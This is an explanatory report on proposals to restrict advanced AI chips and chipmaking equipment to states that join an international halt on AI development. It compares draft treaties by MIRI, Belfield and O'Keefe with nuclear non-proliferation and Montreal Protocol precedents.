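# Reserving Advanced AI Chips and Chipmaking Equipment for States That Join a Halt on AI Development

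## What the chips are and why they might be reserved for states that halt

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for large matrix multiplications, the arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. A few firms in a few countries make nearly all of the advanced ones. Some people who want governments to halt the development of ever more powerful AI have proposed that the governments with authority over those firms allow AI chips, their memory, the machines that make them and rented computing power to go only to states that have accepted the halt.

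A halt regime is an international agreement whose members stop AI development beyond a set limit and let others verify that they have stopped. States that accept its obligations are members, and all others are non-members. The supply condition is the rule that reserves advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for members. It would depend mainly on five supplier states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. As of December 2026, none of them has adopted it.

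### How a chip reaches a data centre

Chip production starts with design, which the American company Nvidia dominates. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of them and for over 66% of the world's AI computing power, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest. The only large designer outside the United States is China's Huawei, with about 6% of the chips in 2025. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to the factories that its rivals use, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

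AI chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. Epoch AI compares each chip's top rated speed on 8-bit numbers, a fast, low-precision format, with the H100's, so a chip with twice the rating counts as two. The unit is rough because real performance varies with the task, but proposals for a halt also use it.

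Most chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it also holds the vast majority of manufacturing capacity in the 3 nm and 5 nm generations of chip technology. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

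TSMC in turn depends on machines that it cannot make. The most complex are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. They print patterns with light whose very short wavelength allows features smaller than a virus. American and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment in a chip factory.

An AI chip can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so manufacturers stack memory in layers and place the stacks right beside the processor. Three firms make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron took 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may have since overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export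 statistics that Samsung led in the third quarter with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to Kwon (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Either way, South Korean firms sell more than four-fifths of the world's HBM. The Chinese memory maker CXMT raised its share of DRAM, the broader class of working memory that includes HBM, from 4% to 10% in a year, but Counterpoint does not list it among HBM suppliers.

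The next step, packaging, joins processor and memory. TSMC sets them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, a method it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), because conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, then TSMC expanded its packaging capacity and memory became the constraint. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

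Finished chips then go to server makers, many of them Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which mount several chips in each machine and wire the machines into racks. The racks go into data centres, where power matters as much as hardware. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 10,000 of them need about ten megawatts, not counting cooling.

Few users of AI computing power own the chips that supply it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone has about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Much of this capacity is for rent. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft,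 Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A customer can therefore use thousands of chips in another country without importing any.

### Training a model and running it

Training produces a model. The developer starts with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and runs enormous quantities of text and other data through them, changing them slightly at each step to improve the model's outputs. Running the model, or inference, uses the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task.

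The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it takes. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and a reasonable guess is that it manages half that in practice. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 32 years and a thousand chips twelve days. A run a hundred times larger, 10^26 FLOP, would take a thousand chips more than three years and ten thousand chips about four months. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year, so developers need very many chips to finish one before it is out of date.

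The chips also have to work together. Each one handles part of the model or a share of the data, and they must combine their results at every step before starting the next. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Developers therefore put the chips in one building, or in a few closely connected ones, with special high-speed networks.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which four of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could just about hold. Serving millions of customers at once takes many chips, but a single user or laboratory can do a lot with a small cluster.

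This gap matters to anyone who wants to stop AI development, because large training runs are conspicuous and there are not many places where they can happen, while small clusters could be almost anywhere.

### What a halt would stop

The most detailed draft of a halt regime, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts its main limit on training for this reason. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that AI much smarter than humans would lead to human extinction if built with anything like present methods.

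The limit is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models whose weights anyone could download in 2025. They took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

Companies could still run existing AI models and sell access to them, and governments and hospitals could keep the AI tools they have. But owners would have to keep their chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were running models and not training new ones. The draft allows nobody to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside those facilities, which is about $500,000 worth of hardware at 2025 prices. On the assumptions above, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned.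 They would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training needs approval, in about a week, so a small unmonitored cluster could carry out runs that need approval.

A cap on chips and FLOP would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Barnett, who is also at MIRI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even the lowest rate would cut the requirement to about a ninth in two years. The draft therefore restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Checking compliance with those restrictions means tracking people and conversations, which is much harder than counting chips.

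### Why supply might be a lever

A trained model is a file that its owner can easily copy, and Barnett argues that no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Chips are physical objects that have to be made and shipped, and only a few companies can make them. Barnett calls this concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. At a minimum, Barnett thinks they should let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime.

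The supply condition would constrain non-members, which could not buy the thousands of chips that a large training run requires or the machines to make their own. It would also reward members, because a halt would not end the demand for chips. Hospitals, banks, armies and software firms in member states would still want to run AI models, and for more people each year. Scher and colleagues suggest "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as one inducement for reluctant states, with sanctions in reserve.

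The strength of the inducement is less certain than the present chip shortage suggests. Developers now want more chips than they can get, partly because they are racing to train larger models. A halt would free the chips used for that training and ease some of the shortage. The inducement would then depend on suppliers' power to refuse sales, which would be only as strong as their agreement with one another. Because American firms also hold most of the existing chips and design most of the new ones, a halt regime without the United States would have very little to offer.

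The constraint also has gaps. Refusing new sales does nothing about the chips a non-member already owns, which stay useful for some time. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A non-member could also run existing models on a small cluster, even if suppliers sold it nothing more. The need to gather chips in one place may weaken too, because several companies are publishing methods for distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites with slower links between them. If these methods became good enough, a state could carry out a large training run on clusters too small for anyone to notice.

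### Where restraint stands in December 2026

Existing restraint on AI development comes from companies and is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official term for AI). The companies committed to four layers of checks on their most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of the four caps the size of a training run, and the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating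 ambition*). A separate executive order lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers may decline (Newsday, 2026). Amodei has since asked for laws that would slow the frontier, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which is very different from offering China chips in return for a halt. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no treaty limits how far any state may develop AI.

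## The proposals: what a state must accept and what it would receive

Four published proposals would tie a state's access to advanced AI chips to its membership in an international agreement. Two are drafts of a halt regime, both from people at MIRI. The other two, from 2024, would let AI development continue under safety rules, so they offer models for tying chip access to membership but not for the halt.

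### Two drafts of a halt

The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, went online in September 2025 alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues published a revised version two months later. Each has fifteen articles, and many are almost word for word the same in both. Both groups offer their text as an illustration, call their numbers guesses and leave many definitions to unwritten annexes.

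A member of either regime would accept the same core duties. It would ban large training runs and some AI research, including research to improve AI chips and chipmaking. Within 120 days it would gather every sizeable chip cluster into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, updated every 90 days. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If other members suspected a hidden site, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

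In return, a member state could obtain AI chips. Article I of both drafts reserves for members any chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, meaning that the regulator approves them unless it has a reason to refuse, while sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Members could freely trade non-AI chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which include phone and laptop processors, but sellers would need authorisation to supply them to non-members.

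A presumption of approval would not guarantee a member supply, because neither draft obliges any company to sell to it or sets a quantity or price. Scher and colleagues would also let the governing council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. A post by MIRI's Technical Governance Team on states that stay outside describes more generous rewards: time on other members' computing clusters for socially useful work, technical help, and cost-sharing by richer members. It also proposes penalties, such as import bans on AI services from non-members. These rewards and bans are not in the articles, so a drafter who wanted states to count on them would have to add them.

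The drafts differ most over who decides. The book draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a yearly conference in which every member has a vote. A 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, settles most matters by majority. Scher and colleagues replace the conference and council with a two-member council of the United States and China. It acts only when both agree, and it could add members later. They argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to consent.

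Any member can block an amendment under the book draft, but under the revised draft an amendment takes effect once Washington and Beijing agree on it. Any other state could therefore find its duties enlarged without its consent. It could escape them only by withdrawing, and it would then lose its chips. It would at least pay less under the revised draft, because the council's members fund the regular budget, whereas the book draft charges every member on a scale derived from UN dues.

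### Two proposals for safety regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, taking the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as models. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safety standards. The standards would grow out of national rules for the largest training runs, which would require developers to notify the government, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and submit it to independent tests. Belfield would start such scrutiny at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI drafts ban training, and expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few models. The proposal is far from a halt, since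 the agency would also promote frontier AI, and Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together.

The agreement would take effect in four phases. First, every advanced chip would get a unique identifier, and sellers would log each transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). The second phase would add a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, with random audits to check the records. In the third, manufacturers would build security features into the chips, such as location checks or a licence that the chip must keep renewing to work. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth phase. This order is sensible because the first three phases would strengthen existing export controls, so governments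 could begin them without agreeing to reserve chips for members. By the time they imposed that restriction, they would have some means of noticing when chips went missing.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer states. They would also coordinate, using export controls and other tools, to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Models without dangerous capabilities would be exempt, and many models that had them could still be sold with safeguards.

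O'Keefe proposes the most generous benefits for members. These could include subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute. O'Keefe treats the benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation, and wants the recipients to lead in deciding what would make the offer attractive.

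| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or regulation | Halt | Halt | Safety regulation | Safety regulation |
| Member accepts | Training and research bans, declared chip sites, inspection | The same, plus US and Chinese sign-off on mid-sized training runs | Agency safety standards, chip tracking | Common safety standards, benefit-sharing, controls on non-members |
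| Member receives | Presumption of approval for chip purchases | The same, under a possible cap on world output | Large purchases of advanced chips | Chips and models, with aid for poorer members |
| Founders | Open, but the five permanent Security Council members have reserved seats | United States and China | United States and allies | United States and democratic allies |
| Equipment sales to members | Agency weighs each sale | United States and China must both agree | No separate terms | No separate terms |
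| Renting by non-members | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed under monitoring | Providers report large jobs | Possible controls on large amounts |
| Penalty for breach | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | The same | No chips until compliant again | Expulsion, loss of hardware and software |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, chips removed or disabled | The same | No terms | No terms |

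### Signature or verified compliance

Under the halt drafts, legal membership is enough to give a state the presumption of approval. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared facility. Belfield would instead make supply depend on a finding that the state complies.

Membership is simpler to establish than compliance, and supplying states as soon as they join gives a hesitant government an early benefit. It also lets a state sign, stock up on chips and equipment, and then cheat. The two MIRI drafts make this easier because neither has an article on accession, and the 120-day deadline for declaring chip clusters runs from the day the agreement enters into force, not from the day a state joins. A state that joined in the third year would either be in breach immediately or have no deadline. The deadline should run from the day each state joins.

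Verified compliance closes that gap, but someone must decide how much proof is enough. Inspectors can compare a register with sales records and visit the sites it lists, but they cannot easily show that there are no other sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers are unsure about data centres of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. If suppliers had to withhold chips until inspectors had ruled out every hidden cluster, they might never release any. It would be more workable to begin supply once the declared sites match the register, and to allow larger shipments as clean inspections accumulate.

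### Who goes first

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China as founders because a halt by either alone would not last. By their estimate, if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause by both, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Other countries would join afterwards, so the offer of chips to a third country would come late.

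Belfield and O'Keefe begin with American allies, which already control most of the supply chain. Belfield thinks China is unlikely to join the proposed agency early on because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open, but warns that the scheme would be seriously weaker without China if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry.

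Much of this disagreement stems from what each proposal requires of its members. Allies can adopt safety rules before China does and still be better off, since the rules reduce accidents and misuse at home. But if they believe, as most of their governments do, that falling behind is dangerous, they cannot stop developing AI for long while China continues. A clause on entry into force could combine the two approaches. The allies would agree on the text and prepare the supply rules, but the halt would bind no state until both the United States and China had joined.

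### Why machines get stricter terms than chips

Both halt drafts let chips move between members almost automatically but require a separate decision on every sale of chipmaking equipment, based on the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or leave the agreement. In the notes to their drafts, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Scher and colleagues both explain that AI chips last only a few years, while the capacity to make them can yield new chips for many. The concern is that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

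Suppose one state leaves the agreement with 10,000 chips and another leaves with a factory that makes 10,000 a year. Five years later, the first state has the same 10,000 chips, now old and partly worn out, while the second has made 50,000, provided it could still get spare parts and materials.

Because of this caution, a member that wants its own chip industry could comply perfectly, buy all the chips it needed and still never get permission to make them. Belfield concedes that critics may attack a chip agreement, as they have attacked the nuclear treaty, for dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. The equipment rule would create a similar division among members.

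In the version by Scher and colleagues, the rule is also broader than its purpose requires. It covers transfers within a member state as well as between members, and the whole council must approve each one. An American toolmaker selling to an AI chip factory in Arizona would need China's consent. If ASML sold a machine to a South Korean factory, the United States and China would decide on the sale, and the Dutch and South Korean governments would have no vote. The book draft avoids the double veto by leaving the assessment to the agency. Another remedy would be exempting replacement machines for factories that inspectors already monitor.

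### Renting chips from outside

Article I of both drafts allows only members to "own or operate" AI chips. According to the notes, non-members could still rent chips inside member states, since inspectors would be watching those chips for banned training, though a lawyer could read Article I as barring such rentals. The notes mention a ban on renting, or even on using AI models over the internet, as a further step "if need be".

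Monitored renting keeps a non-member's computing in buildings that inspectors can enter, and it gives the non-member less reason to smuggle chips or make its own. But it also weakens the incentive to join. A bank that can rent all the computing it needs has little reason to press its government to join, and MIRI's offer of time on members' clusters is worth less if non-members can rent the same machines. O'Keefe's suggestion of controls on "large amounts of cloud computing capacity" points to a compromise in which non-members could rent enough to run ordinary services but only members could rent large amounts.

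### Suspension, expulsion and withdrawal

Neither halt draft has an article on suspending or expelling a member. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block any penalty against itself. Any member could still take Protective Actions on its own, as a last resort, if it had credible evidence that another state was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review these actions, also by consensus.

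The terms for withdrawal are much more detailed. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help to neutralise its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. It would either send them abroad, into custody that the council approves, or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties and that it may not work, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and put up with sanctions rather than give up its weapons programme.

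The clause may also deter states from joining. It covers every cluster in the country, including those the state owned before it became a member. A government that joined and later withdrew would therefore lose chips it could have kept by never joining, although non-members would face pressure and a supply cut-off. The states with the most chips, which the regime most needs, would risk losing the most by signing. Limiting the duty to chips delivered after accession would make joining easier, but a state could then keep its old chips when it left.

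The duty to neutralise clusters applies only to states that withdraw, so if drafters simply added a power to expel members, an expelled state would lose its supply but could keep its clusters intact. A state that wanted to leave would then do better to cheat openly until it was expelled than to withdraw. Suspension would usually work better, because new deliveries would stop while inspections and all other duties continued. Belfield's plan works somewhat like this, since members would refuse chips to a state that failed its assessment and reconsider if it came back into compliance.

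O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a state defect and keep the computing hardware and model weights it had received. Controls built into the chips could reduce this risk. Scher and colleagues add remote deactivation, which the book draft does not include, to the list of verification methods. They also raise the idea of switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. They expect chip controls secure enough to replace on-site monitoring to take another two to five years to develop.

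### One country's way in and out

A hypothetical mid-sized country has 12,000 H100-equivalents in commercial and university data centres and wants 2,000 more for its hospitals and banks. The timetable below comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, with assumptions where the text has gaps.

The country applies, and the United States and China both agree to admit it. The draft has no admission procedure, but a two-member council that decides by consensus would presumably insist on one. The country's parliament bans the prohibited training and research and sets up an agency to enforce the ban. Membership begins on day 0.

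If signing were enough to receive chips, the country could give notice of the transfer on day 1. The draft requires 14 days' notice, so the chips could leave on day 15, more than three months before the country's register of clusters was due. If the country had to be verified first, it would submit the register by day 120, and inspectors might spend 60 days comparing it with sales records and visiting the sites. Notice could then go out on day 180, and the chips could leave on day 194. Either way, the regime's technical body would have to approve the shipment, and inspectors could accompany it to a declared facility. If the country also asked for a lithography machine, an objection from China would block the request.

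Three years later another member reports a cluster of 400 chips that is missing from the register. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the rate assumed earlier, 400 chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in 29 days. The country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Its explanation is poor, so the council approves an inspection. Inspectors enter the site within 24 hours and find the chips. The council orders the country to surrender them, but the country refuses.

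The other members now expel the country, under a clause that would have to be added to the draft. Sellers cancel its next order, but the 14,000 chips it declared are still in its data centres. If it could link them all, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 hours and 10^26 in about twelve weeks. The draft allows a year for dismantling clusters, which is far too long once a government has sent the inspectors home. An expulsion clause would therefore need to require the country to switch off its chips at once, under inspection. Where the chips should go could be settled later. If the country kept them running, the members could no longer put pressure on it by withholding chips. They would have to turn to sanctions and then, if those failed, to sabotage or force.

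## Treaties that already restrict supply to their members

Since 1945, governments have agreed several times to limit whom they supply with dangerous goods. The treaties on ozone and chemical weapons come closest to reserving AI chips and chipmaking equipment for states that join a halt, because they bar members from selling certain chemicals to states that have not joined. Under the nuclear rules, supply depends mainly on whether inspectors can check the buyer's facilities. The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War set no conditions that its targets could meet to get the restricted goods.

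### Nuclear exports: inspection as the condition

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promise not to acquire them. It has 191 members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

Article III(2) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*). Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections the IAEA uses to confirm that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The buyer does not have to be a member, so a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor, accept inspections of it, and make plutonium for bombs in another reactor that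 nobody inspected.

India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters, including France, which was not yet a treaty member, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first guidelines, agreed in 1977, required safeguards only on the exported goods and the material made with them. Strulak (1993), who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that some governments wanted to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. Others refused, mainly to protect their sales, and the group did not meet for more than 13 years. Canada, Australia, Sweden and the United States adopted the stricter rule on their own in the late 1970s. Japan followed in 1989 and Germany in 1990.

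The deadlock ended after the Gulf War of 1991, when suppliers learned how much Iraq's secret weapons programme had relied on industrial goods that they had sold it and that were not on their control lists. Iraq was a treaty member, so membership had not guaranteed compliance. In Warsaw in April 1992, the group agreed to control about 65 kinds of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. It also adopted the full-scope rule, 18 years after India's test. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), suppliers should not authorise exports of nuclear goods to a state without nuclear weapons unless it has a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear activities, with a narrow exception for reactor safety.

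This rule was nearly a membership condition, since the treaty already required members without nuclear weapons to accept such safeguards and very few other states had done so. But it exempted existing contracts. China, which joined the group in 2004, later used that exemption to justify selling two more reactors to Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. If a supply condition for chips also exempted existing contracts, buyers that did not intend to join would have a strong incentive to sign large ones before the condition took effect.

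### India's exemption

The United States led the effort to restore nuclear trade with India, after having led the effort to cut it off. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, but in July 2005 President Bush announced that he would work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with the country (Kerr 2012, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*). Under American law, cooperation first required an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. Other members proposed more than 50 amendments at an August 2008 meeting, then gave way under American pressure in return for about a dozen superficial changes, according to Carnegie Endowment (2008) commentary.

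The 45 governments then in the group approved the exemption on 6 September 2008. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) lists India's promises to separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones, put the civil sites under safeguards, control its own exports and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. India did not have to join the treaty, give up its weapons or stop making material for more. The decision referred to India's promises but did not require supply to end if India broke them. American law did require a cut-off after another Indian test, so American firms could have lost their sales while other countries' firms kept theirs.

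Australia and Japan had policies against nuclear exports to states without full-scope safeguards, and Squassoni thought some countries might keep their embargoes. Both countries have since signed nuclear agreements with India.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group banned sales of technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, which is outside the treaty, had received an exemption from the group's rules in 2008, and its foreign minister told parliament that India's partners had to honour that exemption in full, The Hindu reported.

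The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a voluntary group, now of 48 governments, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Such rules last only while the strongest supplier supports them. A halt regime's supply condition would also face pressure for exemptions from any non-member that Washington wanted as a partner. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of AI chips, could resent limits on their access. The regime could make exemptions harder by writing the supply condition into the treaty, so that changing it would require a formal amendment.

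### Did conditional supply bring states into the nuclear treaty?

The best evidence that it did comes from government archives. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, studied three states that had signed the treaty but had put off ratifying it when India tested its device. In December 1974 Canada announced a stricter export policy that ruled out nuclear deals with states that had not ratified.

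South Korea wanted Canadian reactors, and it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975. Canada's foreign minister had written in January that the sale depended on ratification, and by 26 February a Canadian diplomat in Seoul had learned that President Park had decided to ratify. The US Senate resolution that many scholars cite when crediting American pressure, which would have held up a reactor loan, came nine days after that.

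In March 1975, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told the Italian government that Canada would consider its request for uranium only after Italy ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials hinted that fuel and credit might become harder to get. Italy ratified the treaty in May, and Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained privately that its uranium suppliers had made deliveries conditional on ratification.

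Japan did not ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until June 1976. American officials suggested that its fuel supplies would be more secure if it joined, but the United States had weakened that argument by planning to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Japanese opponents of the treaty cited those plans as proof that Japan could get fuel without joining. In 1972, President Nixon had also privately advised Japan's prime minister to take his time over ratifying, to keep potential enemies worried. Japan ratified only after the United States had tightened its terms for Egypt and Israel and repeatedly assured Tokyo that it wanted ratification.

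Gibbons (2019) used case studies in *Supply to Deny* and concluded that offers of nuclear technology had been effective in persuading states to join.

*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers mostly used them to strengthen allies, build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, support other democracies. A wish to reward non-proliferation explained very little. According to O'Mahoney, Fuhrmann also found that treaty membership either made no difference to the help a state received or reduced its chances of an agreement.

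O'Mahoney suggests that the two can be reconciled if the states that most feared losing supply ratified before anyone cut them off, so that successful threats left no refusals to count. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since the data would look the same whether a threat had worked or had never been needed. Pessimists go further and argue that states join because they already have little intention of building weapons, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

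Archival records provide convincing evidence that pressure over nuclear supplies led Italy and South Korea to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since officials there explained their own decisions. The evidence for Japan is somewhat less convincing. All three were American allies that relied on foreign nuclear technology and had already signed the treaty, so the pressure only had to get them to ratify it. It did not work on India, Pakistan or Israel, which wanted weapons more than trade.

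Supply can also help a state do what a treaty forbids. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann found that states receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats, and that even training scientists raised the odds. South Korea continued its secret weapons programme until December 1976, twenty months after it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it reactors, then violated the treaty and withdrew.

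### Ozone: a ban on trade with non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989, and Article 4 restricts trade with non-members. The current text, published by UNEP as *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. In the original 1987 text, also published by UNEP, the export ban applied only to developing-country members.

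The article also covers products that contain the chemicals. Members agreed to list these products and stop importing them from non-members, which threatened any non-member that exported refrigerators or air conditioners. They also considered banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided that this was not feasible.

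Two further clauses would be useful in a halt regime. The first lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that the non-member complies fully with the treaty's limits and has submitted its data. A similar clause would suit Taiwan, which most treaties do not admit. The second treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so every state has a new reason to accept the change each time members tighten the treaty.

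Membership in the Montreal Protocol became universal in 2009. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts 46 initial members, including all the major producers, and credits the "carrots" of free trade and financial aid for the growth that followed. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the restrictions on trade with non-members were decisive, because the more states joined, the more trade an outsider stood to lose.

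Other inducements to join arrived at about the same time. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help. Chemical companies were also bringing substitutes to market, which made giving up CFCs cheaper for everyone. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised trade ratified the protocol's amendments faster, but this is indirect evidence because it does not isolate the effect of Article 4. The case that Article 4 led states to join is reasonable for those that exported refrigerators and electronics, but weak for large poor countries, which wanted money.

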